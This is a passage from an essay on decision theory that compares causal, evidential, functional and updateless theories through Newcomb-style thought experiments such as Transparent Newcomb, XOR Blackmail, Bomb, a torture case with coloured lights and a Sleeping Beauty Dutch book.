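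She keeps from the update only what does not depend on her output, such as whether the predictor is making one of his rare mistakes. Suppose he is 99% accurate and she initially thought she was equally likely to take one box or both on seeing a full one. When she sees a full box, she is 99% sure that he has judged her correctly, and she takes one box. But if she had initially been 99.9% sure that she would take both, she would conclude from the full box that he has probably misjudged her. If she holds that mistake fixed while she varies her output, taking both looks better. She switches to taking both when her initial probability of taking one box falls below about 1%. An FDT agent has no such threshold, because she never infers anything about the predictor's accuracy from the full box.

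The order of the steps also explains the unsettled entry in the table. MacDermott and colleagues write the value of an act for an updating functional agent as E[U | do(act = *a*), *x*], counting logical consequences as effects. In Pearl's notation, this means the agent first supposes the act and then keeps only the cases in which *x* still occurs. If she supposes that she takes both boxes and keeps only the cases with a full box, she gets $1,001,000, so she takes both. If she supposes that she pays and keeps only the cases in which the letter comes, her house is sound, so she pays, as she would under EDT. MacDermott and colleagues nevertheless expect this theory to disagree with EDT about XOR Blackmail, though they call the judgement intuitive and give no calculation. To refuse, the agent would have to update on the letter first and then keep the resulting probability of termites fixed while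 she compares acts.

TDT differs from UDT when the agent observes something that does not depend on its output. In Dai's version of Counterfactual Mugging, a program starts with $100 and a predictor named Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, he adds $10,000 if he predicts that the program would have paid on heads. Under UDT the program pays when asked, because a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 and a policy of refusing is worth $100. Under TDT the program keeps the money, because it has learned that the coin landed heads and no output would change that.

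### Suppositions that contradict logic

A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so logic determines what it returns for a given input. If F(full) is "one box", it could not have been "both boxes". But to compare her options, a functional agent has to work out what would happen if F(full) were "both boxes". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

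She might try to avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if she used a *different* procedure, as she certainly could have. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this does not help, because the predictor has studied the procedure she actually uses. If she imagines using another one while he still studies the old one, her hypothetical act no longer matches his forecast, and she is reasoning like a causal agent again. To restore the match, she would have to imagine that his model of the old procedure gives a new output, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

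They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although its falsehood may be a contradiction. It also seems natural to say that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. These examples show that such reasoning is possible, but the first is only partly comparable to the functional agent's case. The mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is true, whereas the agent may know which box she will take and still have to suppose otherwise.

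Soares and Fallenstein examine two attempts to make UDT precise. In one, the agent searches for formal proofs of statements of the form "if the procedure returns this policy, the result is that outcome", starting with the best outcome, and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. This gives the right answer in Retro Blackmail, because the search finds a proof that refusing leads to no blackmail and finds no such proof for paying. But suppose we use the same search to evaluate a program that always returns "low", when its options "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. We can prove that the program does not return "medium". Since a false statement implies everything, we can also prove that if it returns "medium", the result is 3. The search may therefore recommend "medium" based on an outcome that "medium" would never produce.

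An agent that uses the search to make its own choice avoids this problem. If it proved that it would not adopt some policy, it could also prove that the policy led to the best outcome, and it would then adopt it. This contradiction cannot arise if the proof system is consistent. The trivial program still shows that "if it returned this, that would follow" means something other than logical implication. The search also requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, and it may find no useful proof where outcomes depend on chance. Replacing proof with conditional probability would bring back the evidential agent's division by zero whenever the agent was certain of its own output.

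Their other attempt is a graph with logical as well as causal arrows, the approach that Yudkowsky and Soares later took in FDT. Someone has to draw the arrows, and a general method for doing so would have to recognise the agent's procedure in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. It would also have to handle an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and predictors who work from a rough model of her. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT needs theories of counterpossibles and of similarity between procedures, and that it had neither.

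In 2023 MacDermott and colleagues compared what each kind of agent would have to find out. An evidential agent can record what similar agents do and how they fare. A causal agent needs an experiment that randomly assigns acts to such agents, or policies if she is choosing a policy, in a way that the predictor could not foresee. A functional agent needs to know what would happen if every instance of her procedure gave a different output, and no experimenter can make a mathematical function do that. They wrote that nobody could yet say, even in principle, how she might find out. Yudkowsky had objected in 2009 that causal decision theorists also take their counterfactuals as given. But he and Soares later acknowledged that Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for logical dependence.

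In Transparent Newcomb and XOR Blackmail, we can fill in the arrows from the stories, because the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent would reason and the presence of termites does not. A predictor who relied partly on her reasoning and partly on her age, her upbringing and how people like her have chosen before would be harder to represent. His record might be excellent, but a functional agent would still need to know how much the chance of a full box would change if only her output were different. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to justify leaving the $1,000. To decide whether the rise is that large, she would need the theory of logical dependence that FDT lacks.

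## First dispute: whether to keep to the plan that was best before looking

Before looking at box B, an agent facing a 99% accurate predictor does best to plan to take only that box if it is full. Once she sees the million, she can get another $1,000 by dropping the plan. Under causal and evidential decision theory she drops it, and under the updateless theories she keeps to it. All sides accept both calculations but disagree about whether the earlier one should still guide her once she knows what is in the box.

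### Binding oneself in advance

Suppose someone warns the agent before the predictor has examined her, and offers her a contract under which she forfeits $2,000 if she takes both boxes when B is full. Without the contract she will always take both, which has a prior value of $11,000. With it she will take one box if B is full and both if it is empty, which is worth $990,010. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,010 for the contract, whether she follows CDT or EDT. If the offer comes later, the two theories give different answers:

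| When the offer comes | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | signs | signs |
| After the forecast, before she looks | declines | signs |
| After she sees that B is full | declines | declines |

After the forecast, signing can no longer cause the predictor to fill the box, but until she looks, it would still be evidence that he has filled it.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument from precommitment on the earliest offer. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and can cost money, but an agent who acts as she would have bound herself to act needs no contract. They also expect the correct theory of rational choice to endorse its own use. CDT does not, because a causal agent who foresaw such problems would change herself so that she would not follow CDT in them. Some causal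 theorists, including Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

But signing the contract and leaving the $1,000 have different effects. Signing early makes it likely that the predictor will fill the box. Leaving the $1,000 in front of a full box only makes the agent $1,000 poorer. A causal theorist can therefore call the first act rational and the second irrational without contradicting herself. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues this way in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), separating the question of which dispositions are good to have from that of which choices are sensible when one makes them. In one of the post's examples, a government tortures everyone who accepts FDT. People there would have an excellent reason to give the theory up, but the torture would not show that the theory was false.

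MacAskill builds this distinction into a view he calls global CDT, which applies the causal test separately to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else that can be evaluated. On this view, the best disposition is to take one box, but the best act is to take both boxes. Anyone with the best disposition will therefore perform the worse act. MacAskill accepts that it can be rational to have a disposition that leads to an irrational act.

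Yudkowsky and Soares reply that for practical purposes only the act matters. The predictor responds to what the agent would do in front of a full box, and the contract helps her only by changing that, so she doesn't need it if she would leave the $1,000 anyway. This is correct, but it shows only that the disposition is worth having, which the causal theorist grants. To show that the act is also rational, they need the premise that it is rational to act on any disposition it is rational to acquire. This premise has some support, because an agent has the disposition only if she really will leave the $1,000. Someone who tells her to acquire it and then take both boxes is giving her advice she cannot fully follow. The causal theorist can answer that the two pieces of advice are for different times, and that the second is for an agent who finds herself still free to choose.

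*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post of July 2026, keeps the updateless verdicts but drops the claim that the later act is rational. (LessWrong is the web forum where much of the work on updateless theories first appeared.) The post proposes that readers make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Making this commitment is sensible even by causal standards, since it may influence predictors the reader has not yet met. Someone who has made it and then sees a full box leaves the $1,000 behind out of loyalty to her earlier self, much as people get up early because they resolved to the night before.

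This makes one-boxing easier to understand, but the answer now depends on the agent's history. If she first hears of the predictor while looking at a full box, she has no earlier commitment to keep. Under UDT and Meacham's theory she would still take one box, since neither requires an actual commitment. A commitment also can't influence the prediction if she makes it after the predictor has studied her. The post argues that this is unimportant in practice because nobody has been predicting ordinary people closely enough for it to matter.

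### Paying not to look

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, since she can always ignore it and act as she would have without it. An evidential agent facing Transparent Newcomb cannot ignore what she sees. If she sees that the predictor's box is full, she will take both boxes, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left it empty, so she would pay to be blindfolded before seeing it.

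Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a case of this kind called Optional Newcomb. Box B is opaque, and the predictor has already filled it if and only if he expected the agent to take only that box. The experimenters will tell her what is in it unless she pays them $1. She then takes either Box B or both boxes. The predictor is good at predicting both whether she will pay and which boxes she will take.

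Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate and that she knows she will follow EDT throughout. If she keeps her dollar, she will learn what is in the box and take both boxes whatever she learns, so she expects $11,000. If she pays, she will choose without knowing and take one box, so she expects $989,999. She would pay up to $979,000 to stay ignorant. Isaacs and Levinstein do not think this is the worst that can be said about EDT, because paying stops her later self from making a choice that she now regards as a mistake. She would prefer to keep the dollar and commit to taking one box, but the experimenters do not offer her that option.

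The case doesn't count against CDT. A causal agent keeps her dollar because she takes both boxes whether or not she knows what is in them. A functional agent also keeps her dollar, because she will take one box whatever she learns.

An evidentialist can reply that information sometimes hurts even rational people if others know they have it. An insurer who knows that a customer has seen the result of a genetic test may refuse to sell her a policy that would have suited them both before she saw it. Similarly, the evidential agent suffers because the predictor knows how she would respond to what she saw. This is a fair defence of her wish for a blindfold. But if the insurer could trust the customer to ignore the result, she could see it and still get her policy. A functional agent is like that customer, so she has no need to pay to avoid looking.

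### The traveller who has reached town

Many people who would take both boxes feel differently about Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if he expects her to pay him once they reach town. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, he wants $1,000 from a cash machine, cannot enforce payment, and detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so she would refuse if she followed CDT or EDT. She therefore cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her to die.

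Yudkowsky and Soares say that paying the driver is precisely equivalent to taking one box from two full ones. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome shows this:

| In the desert or in town | Result | Result plus $1,001,000 | In Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches town and pays | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | B full, takes one box |
| Reaches town and keeps the money | $0 | $1,001,000 | B full, takes both |
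| Stays in the desert | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | B empty, takes both |

The prior values match as well. A traveller who would pay expects to lose $10,990, and one who would not pay expects to lose $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same amount the contract was worth to the agent facing the boxes. The cases differ only in that a traveller whom the driver leaves behind has no further choice, while an agent with an empty box B can still choose whether to take the $1,000.

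Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two reasons why people would pay the driver but take both boxes. The vivid image in one story is money left in a box, while in the other it is death in the desert. The traveller would also, by not paying, betray someone who had saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions so easily swayed by framing deserve little trust.

The moral explanation would help the causal theorist. If the traveller cares about keeping promises or repaying kindness, then dollars no longer represent everything she values, and she may have an ordinary causal reason to pay. We can test this explanation by removing the benefactor. Suppose an unmanned vehicle carries her to town if it predicts that she will throw $1,000 into a river when she arrives. Nobody has been kind to her, and nobody will receive the money. Someone who would pay the driver but would not throw the money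 into the river was responding to the debt, and is not being inconsistent.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a harsher case, with no benefactor. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if he expects that, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. You have now been awake for thirty years. Under FDT you should cut off the leg, provided that being awake is worth more to you than the leg. Bentham's Bulldog calls this crazy, because you are certain to be awake already. Yet the case has the same structure as the traveller's, with a leg in place of $1,000. A one-boxer has to accept this verdict too, or explain why the principle holds for money but not for legs. She can point out that people regularly agree to lose a limb in order to live, but they do so while losing it can still save them, and here you have already been woken.

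### Bomb

The complaint common to all these cases is that the agent knowingly takes less than she could have. Schwarz made it about a full box and a $1 blackmail demand. In MacAskill's 2019 case Bomb, the potential loss is much greater. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to find out which box she would choose, and he put a bomb in Left if and only if he expected her to take Right. He errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. He left a note explaining that he predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that no predictor will ever examine her again, so her choice cannot earn her a useful reputation.

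She pays the $100 under CDT and EDT, but under FDT, as MacAskill applies it, she takes Left, because if her procedure's output were "Left", the simulation would have done the same, the box would be empty, and she would save $100. She then burns to death. He considers this choice more implausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. It also violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, because she is certain of each act's outcome and chooses the worse one. He answers the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain by saying that she is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle about near-certainty would work just as well.

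The updateless calculation treats the choice as a bet made before the predictor acted. Let *D* be a sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. Being disposed to take Left on seeing the bomb costs her *D* / 10²⁴ on average, and being disposed to take Right costs her almost exactly $100. Left is therefore the better bet unless *D* exceeds $10²⁶. Almost everyone takes far greater risks than this to save $100, for example by crossing a road. The difficulty is that the agent in front of the bomb already knows she has lost the bet.

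Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, compared the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, then complains that the bet no longer looks rational. He thinks a decision problem should specify precisely how agents come to face it, and that a policy should be judged by how well it does across all the situations this produces. Bomb does specify this, and an agent who would take Left has almost no chance of seeing a bomb.

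The comparison with the gambler assumes part of what is in dispute. The gambler has nothing left to decide once the dice have fallen, but the agent can still take Right. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has lost and can walk away without paying. He faces the same question as the hitchhiker, which is whether to pay.

MacAskill had already objected to judging acts by the prior. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then you tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado is the better choice by your old probabilities, yet you should obviously take hummus. Demski answered that the policy with the highest prior value is to take whichever you turn out to like. Under that policy you take hummus, so an updateless agent makes the same choice here as one who updates. The two kinds of agent choose differently only where something responds to how the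 agent would act in situations other than her own, as the predictor does in Bomb.

MacAskill does not specify what the simulation saw, and another commenter showed that this detail matters. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the predictor learned nothing about how she would respond to one. She can then plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, at no cost, just as an agent facing Transparent Newcomb can safely take the $1,000 when box B is empty. An updateless agent who sees the bomb would therefore take Right. The case divides the theories only if the predictor predicted what she would do on seeing a bomb, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rewrites the case to make this explicit.

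Even then, Bomb differs from Transparent Newcomb in when the sacrifice comes. A one-boxer gives up $1,000 when she is about to collect a million that her disposition helped to bring her. An agent disposed to take Left finds a bomb there only if the predictor has misjudged her, so she dies for a policy that has brought her nothing. Someone could reasonably accept the first sacrifice and find the second absurd, but she could not defend that combination by prior values, which favour both sacrifices, or by Guaranteed Payoffs, which rules out both.

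*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, another post of July 2026, compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist encrypts a company's data and demands $100 for its return. He loses something if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company known to refuse is almost always safe. Once in a trillion trillion times, he wrongly expects such a company to pay, and it loses its data because of the policy that protected it in all the other cases. According to the post, critics judge the choice in that one case while defenders judge the policy across all cases, and the word "rational" does not settle which of them is right.

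The comparison explains why a policy can be worth having even though it sometimes leads to disaster. It does not show that game theorists would side with the defenders, because they use two standards that favor different answers here. As Demski notes, if we treat Bomb as a one-player game, the updateless answer is the best strategy for the game as a whole, while the causal answer comes from requiring each choice to be the best one from that point on.

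The agent's psychology also matters. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes someone who has made the great commitment, sees the bomb, weeps and reaches for Right, but finds that she cannot betray her past self. The post treats it as an open empirical question whether a person could keep her commitment with her life at stake. If she could not, a good predictor would have foreseen that she would take Right despite her commitment, so the bomb would be no surprise.

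### How often the predictor errs

The updateless verdict in Bomb depends on the predictor's error rate, although the error rate does not affect what either act would now cause. The same is true in Mechanical Blackmail, Yudkowsky and Soares's case of an automatic blackmail program. A policy of refusing is best there as long as the chance of being wrongly blackmailed is below 0.1%, which is the $1,000 demand divided by the $1,000,000 damage. Once the program is running, a causal or evidential agent pays at any error rate, because paying loses her less. An updateless agent in the same situation refuses if the error rate is 0.09% but pays if it is 0.11%.

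This looks arbitrary to a critic, because the error rate measures how often people like the agent end up in this situation, and she already knows that she is in it. A defender replies that the error rate determines how much a disposition to refuse costs. If mistakes are rare, the disposition keeps her out of the situation almost every time, but if they are common enough, it costs more than it saves. The two sides disagree about whether the rarity of a situation matters to what one should do in it.

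In Bomb the corresponding threshold is $100 / *D*. If burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing $10 million, an updateless agent takes Left only if the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 cases. A real person who saw the bomb would have trouble being that sure. She might have misunderstood the rules, or the predictor might be a fraud who puts a bomb in Left for everyone. If she had given such possibilities more than one chance in 100,000 when forming her plan, the best plan would have been to take Right, so an updateless agent with ordinary doubts would pay the $100. This makes Bomb less alarming as a guide to how such agents would behave, but MacAskill rules out these doubts by stipulation, and he is objecting to the principle.

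### An agent who may be the simulation

Some defenders deny that the agent in front of the bomb knows her situation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post of August 2025, argues that if the predictor simulated her, the simulated agent also saw a bomb and a note, and could not tell that she was simulated. So the agent cannot be sure she is real. If she is the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and leads the predictor to leave the box empty, which saves the real agent $100.

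If this is right, it also changes the usual verdicts in Transparent Newcomb. Suppose the predictor forecasts by running a perfect simulation of the agent in front of a full box, and suppose that the simulated agent cares about how much money the real one gets. An agent who sees a full box then gives some probability *s* to being the simulation. If she is, taking only box B causes the predictor to fill the real box, which makes the real agent at least $999,000 richer. If she is real, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. A causal agent therefore takes one box if

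999,000*s* > 1,000(1 − *s*),

which holds whenever *s* is above 0.1%. She needs no updateless theory for this, since she is counting only the effects of her act.

An evidential agent also takes one box. If the simulation is perfect, someone who would take both boxes sees a full one only while she is being simulated, because the predictor then leaves the real box empty. Taking both would therefore show that she is the simulation and that the real agent will get $1,000, while taking one would mean that the real agent gets $1,000,000. She can no longer infer from seeing a full box that the million is there, so updating on what she sees no longer leads her to take both.

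The results are less uniform in Bomb. An evidential agent can conclude that if she takes Left on seeing the bomb, she is almost certainly the simulation. She therefore compares *D* / 10²⁴ with $100, exactly as an updateless agent does, and takes Left. A causal agent makes whichever choice she expects to make. If she expects to take Right, the simulated agent and the real one both see a bomb, so she may well be the real one, and she takes Right. If she expects to take Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, so Left looks safe and she takes it.

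All of this depends on details that the problems need not include. One reader of the 2025 post replaced the simulation with a careful analysis of the agent's brain. The agent then has no particular reason to suspect that she is simulated, yet a functional agent would apparently still take Left, because the forecast still depends on her decision procedure. Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent knows she is real. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes an agent clever enough to tell whether she is simulated, who would take one box when simulated and both when real. The predictor would fill the box for her and lose the extra $1,000.

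The argument also works only if the simulated agent cares about the real one. Decision theorists usually assume that agents are selfish, and Bentham's Bulldog points out that a selfish simulation would have no reason to enrich somebody else. The commenter who asked what the simulation saw thought this showed a limit of UDT. A UDT agent assigns values to whole histories of the world, with no marker for which person in them is "me", so it has to care equally about all its copies. The commenter considered this acceptable for an artificial agent, which need not have selfish values, but a problem for humans, who plausibly do have them. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left before she opened her eyes. That is true, but we still have to ask whether she should act as she would have bound herself to act.

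The simulation argument can therefore give a causal or evidential agent an ordinary reason to take one box, if she might be a simulation and cares about the person being simulated. It cannot support the updateless answer in general, because an updateless agent takes one box even when she is certain she is real.

### How much to forget

An agent who asks what she would have committed to has to ask it from some earlier standpoint. In Transparent Newcomb, the obvious choice is the moment before she looks, when she knows the predictor's rule but not what is in the box. But she may never have been in that position, because she may have learned the rule only after seeing the million. She then has to construct the standpoint by setting aside what she knows about the box's contents and keeping the rest of her knowledge, and she needs a reason for setting aside that knowledge in particular.

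Going back to an actual earlier time has its own difficulties. As a child, the agent had many false beliefs and had never heard of predictors, and few people would want to live by the policies they would have chosen as children. If we imagine a wiser child instead, we have to decide what that child knows. Meacham's theory and Dai's program both start from a standpoint much further back than the moment before she looks. Meacham's theory uses the probabilities the agent started out with, and Dai's program begins with probabilities over every world it might be running in.

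Which plan is best can depend on how early the agent chooses it. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives a million dollars to people he expects to take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a benefactor does the same for Transparent Newcomb, rewarding people he expects would take both boxes on seeing B full, and is also 99% accurate. Before the agent knows which of the two she will meet, a disposition to take one box is worth $979,010 if she meets the usual predictor and costs her $980,000 if she meets the benefactor. Her best policy at that point is to take one box only if she thinks she is at least slightly more likely to meet the usual predictor.

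Now she faces the usual predictor's boxes and sees that B is full. If she sets aside only what she has just seen, she takes one box. But she takes both if she also sets aside which predictor she has met, and had once thought the benefactor more likely. Updateless theorists who want the usual verdict must either choose the later standpoint, where she knows which predictor she has met but not what is in B, or assume that benefactors like this one are less likely than the usual predictors.

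Demski requires every problem to come with a way of putting agents into it, which gives a partial answer. The story of Transparent Newcomb includes a predictor, a rule and an error rate, so the agent should take those for granted when she compares policies. This works for thought experiments because their writers have decided what to include. Someone who meets a predictor in real life has no given story, and she could describe how she got there in many ways.

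Whether she should set aside things she has learned by calculation is a harder question still. In Counterfactual Mugging, Omega flips a coin, asks for $100 on heads, and on tails rewards those who would have paid. Suppose he uses a distant digit of pi instead of the coin. An agent who has worked out the digit knows that the other result was never possible. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* uses a deterministic coin of this kind against MacAskill's global CDT. Once a global CDT agent has learned the result, she no longer considers the alternative, even when she is evaluating dispositions instead of acts, so she will not pay. To pay, she would have to set aside the arithmetic that gave her the digit while keeping all the arithmetic she needs to compare policies.

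The choice of standpoint matters much less in XOR Blackmail. If the agent sets aside more of what she knows about her house, the probability of termites changes, but refusing has the better prior value for every probability below 1. The updateless answer would change only if she set aside enough to take seriously a different predictor who rewards people for paying letter-writers.

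## Second dispute: whether an act should count as news about what it cannot change

An evidential agent pays the letter-writer because paying would be good news about her house. A causal or updateless agent refuses because paying would not affect the termites. David Lewis objected to the evidential reasoning long before anyone posed this problem. In his 1981 essay *Causal Decision Theory*, he wrote that noncausal decision theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that its followers act to get good news about things they can't control. He also wrote that it commends the ostrich as rational, because the bird supposedly hides its head from danger. *Cheating Death in Damascus* introduces XOR Blackmail to illustrate this charge.

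### Why Newcomb's problem is a poor test

Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but chose the wrong case. To show why, they write the theories in a common form. Let *K* stand for the facts that the agent's act does not influence, and *C* for those it does. The value of an act *a* is then

the sum, over all *K*, of weight(*K*) × the sum, over all *C*, of P(*C* | *K*, *a*) × U(*K*, *C*, *a*).

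EDT uses the weight P(*K* | *a*), and CDT uses P(*K*). Managing the news then means letting the act change the weights on facts it does not influence.

Like CDT, FDT uses P(*K*), but its *K* covers only what does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Newcomb's predictor forecasts that output, so his forecast is not part of *K*, and a functional agent takes one box without treating her act as news. An agent who follows Meacham's theory also takes one box, because she would have bound herself to do so. One-boxing therefore does not show that an agent is managing the news, although an evidential agent may one-box for that reason.

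The evidentialist also has a reasonable defence in Newcomb's problem. To know how well she would do by taking one box, she needs to consider only the worlds where she does so, and P(*K* | *a*) is how likely *K* is in those worlds. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that, put this way, her policy is far from clearly irrational.

XOR Blackmail is a better test because the termites belong to *K* under all these theories. Neither the agent's act nor the output of her procedure influences whether there are termites, so if she assigns them a different probability when she imagines paying, she is managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the case supports Lewis, but it relies on an exotic predictor, and they wanted a case without one.

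### The Torture case

In their case, Torture, an organisation has abducted John. His captors privately toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will eventually free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, they put him through two rounds with a coloured light. If the coin landed tails, the light flashes red with probability 90% and green with probability 10%. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed.

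When John sees green, he has nothing to decide. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it will certainly flash red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he will decide the same way whenever he sees red. He now sees red. Should he pay?

His dollar buys a second red light if this is round 1 and nothing if it is round 2. Either way, the coin has already landed. CDT and FDT agree that he should keep his money.

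Under EDT, John pays. If he does not pay on seeing red, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, a red light is weaker evidence of torture, because he may be in round 2 and the light may be red only because he paid in round 1. Someone who pays sees red in round 2 with probability 99% if the coin landed tails and 19% if it landed heads. A red light in round 2 therefore gives a probability of torture of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.19), or about 0.84, while in round 1 it still gives 0.9. Since John cannot tell the rounds apart, his probability of torture if he pays is between these figures.

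Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that predicts migraines and warns its customers the day before. For an extra fee, it will send false warnings at random, which makes each warning less alarming. The fee does not prevent any migraines, and even an evidential agent would not pay it. But a customer who has just received a warning would be pleased to learn that she had paid the fee. John has forgotten what he did, so paying now is evidence that he paid before. He can therefore get this kind of good news by paying now.

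### What a red light tells John

How much paying lowers John's probability of torture depends on how likely he thinks each round is. This raises a dispute about self-locating belief, which is belief about where or when one is rather than what the world is like. One view, which the philosopher Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, is that evidence about one's own position should not change one's beliefs about the world. On this view, John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once. The chance of that is 0.59 whether or not he is disposed to pay, because he has to see a red light before he can rig the device. His probability of torture is 0.495 / 0.59, or about 0.84, in both cases, so an evidential agent who accepts the thesis keeps his dollar.

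Isaacs and Levinstein report that most philosophers reject the thesis, and they describe an odd consequence of it. Suppose the captors replace each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. John is now sure to see both colours at least once. The thesis then implies that the flashes give him no evidence about the coin, even though one sequence is much more common when the coin landed tails.

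They also have a version that works even if the thesis is true. A second fair coin decides whether the light is bright in round 1 and dim in round 2, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light. The table shows what happens to 2,000 prisoners who would pay on seeing any red light and 2,000 who would not, with the coin landing tails for half of each group.

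| | Tails: see a dim red light | Heads: see a dim red light | Chance of torture, given a dim red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 945 of 1,000 | 145 of 1,000 | 86.7% |
| Would not pay | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 90% |

Paying lowers John's probability of torture from 0.9 to about 0.867, even though the captors torture 1,000 payers and 1,000 non-payers. Compared with the non-payers, 45 more tortured people and 45 more safe people among the payers see a dim red light, so the light is a weaker sign of torture for them. John pays at most $2 over the two rounds, so under EDT he pays if escaping torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

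An evidentialist could defend this in the same way she defends paying the letter-writer. Of the prisoners who see a dim red light, those who pay are tortured less often, and John knows that he has seen one. But in Torture the prisoners create this correlation themselves, by paying to see more red lights, whereas in XOR Blackmail the predictor creates it by choosing whom to write to. This difference makes it harder to regard the prisoners' better record as a reason to pay.

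Isaacs and Levinstein say that all major views about self-locating belief support the calculation in the two-brightness version. Those views disagree mainly about worlds that contain different numbers of people or experiences, and John has two experiences whatever happens. The example also doesn't require memory loss, since John could instead have a twin who is sure to make the same choices.

The two-brightness version relies more heavily on the assumption that John always decides alike. How likely he is to see a dim red light depends on what he does when he sees a bright one, because only a payment in round 1 can change the light in round 2. Paying when the light is dim is good news only because it indicates that he also pays when it is bright. Isaacs and Levinstein say that he would prefer paying on every red light to paying at only one brightness, but they leave out the calculation, which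 seems to contradict them. Once he sees a dim red light, the best news would be that he pays only on bright ones, because his probability of torture would still be 0.867 and he would save a dollar. The case works because the story rules out paying at one brightness and not the other.

### A sure loss for Sleeping Beauty

A similar assumption can make an evidential agent certain to lose money. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) starts from a well-known puzzle about self-locating belief. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2, while "thirders" think she should assign it 1/3.

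A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty buys a bet for 15 that returns 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she buys another for 10 that returns 20 if it landed heads. She loses 5 either way. But an evidential halfer will not buy the second bet, because she assumes that if the coin landed tails she buys it on both days. She therefore weighs a gain of 10 against an equally likely loss of 20.

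EDT therefore seemed to protect halfers, and a later proof by Rachael Briggs supported this. Halfers still use this defence. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), for example, argues for the halfer position and rejects CDT as unsuitable for the problem.

Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. In his variant she wakes on both days, in a room whose colour can differ. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's, so that black follows white and white follows black. A bookmaker offers her two bets:

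- before the experiment, a bet that costs 20 and returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey",
- each time she wakes in a white or black room, a bet that costs 24 and returns 33 if it lands "opposite".

If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 whatever happens:

| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | gains 22 | loses 20 |
| Bets on waking | loses 24 once | gains 9 twice |
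| Total | loses 2 | loses 2 |

The first bet is worth 1 on average, so both causal and evidential agents accept it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three of the four possible pairs of rooms include a white one, and these three are equally likely, so the probability of "opposite" is 2/3. Halfers and thirders should agree about this, because no pair includes more than one white room. A causal agent values the bet she is offered at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines it.

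An evidential agent reasons that the white and black rooms put her in symmetrical positions, so if she accepts in one, she accepts in the other. She then wins twice if the second coin landed "opposite". The bet seems worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts it. She would reason the same way in a black room. But before the experiment, she would have valued a policy of accepting such bets at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

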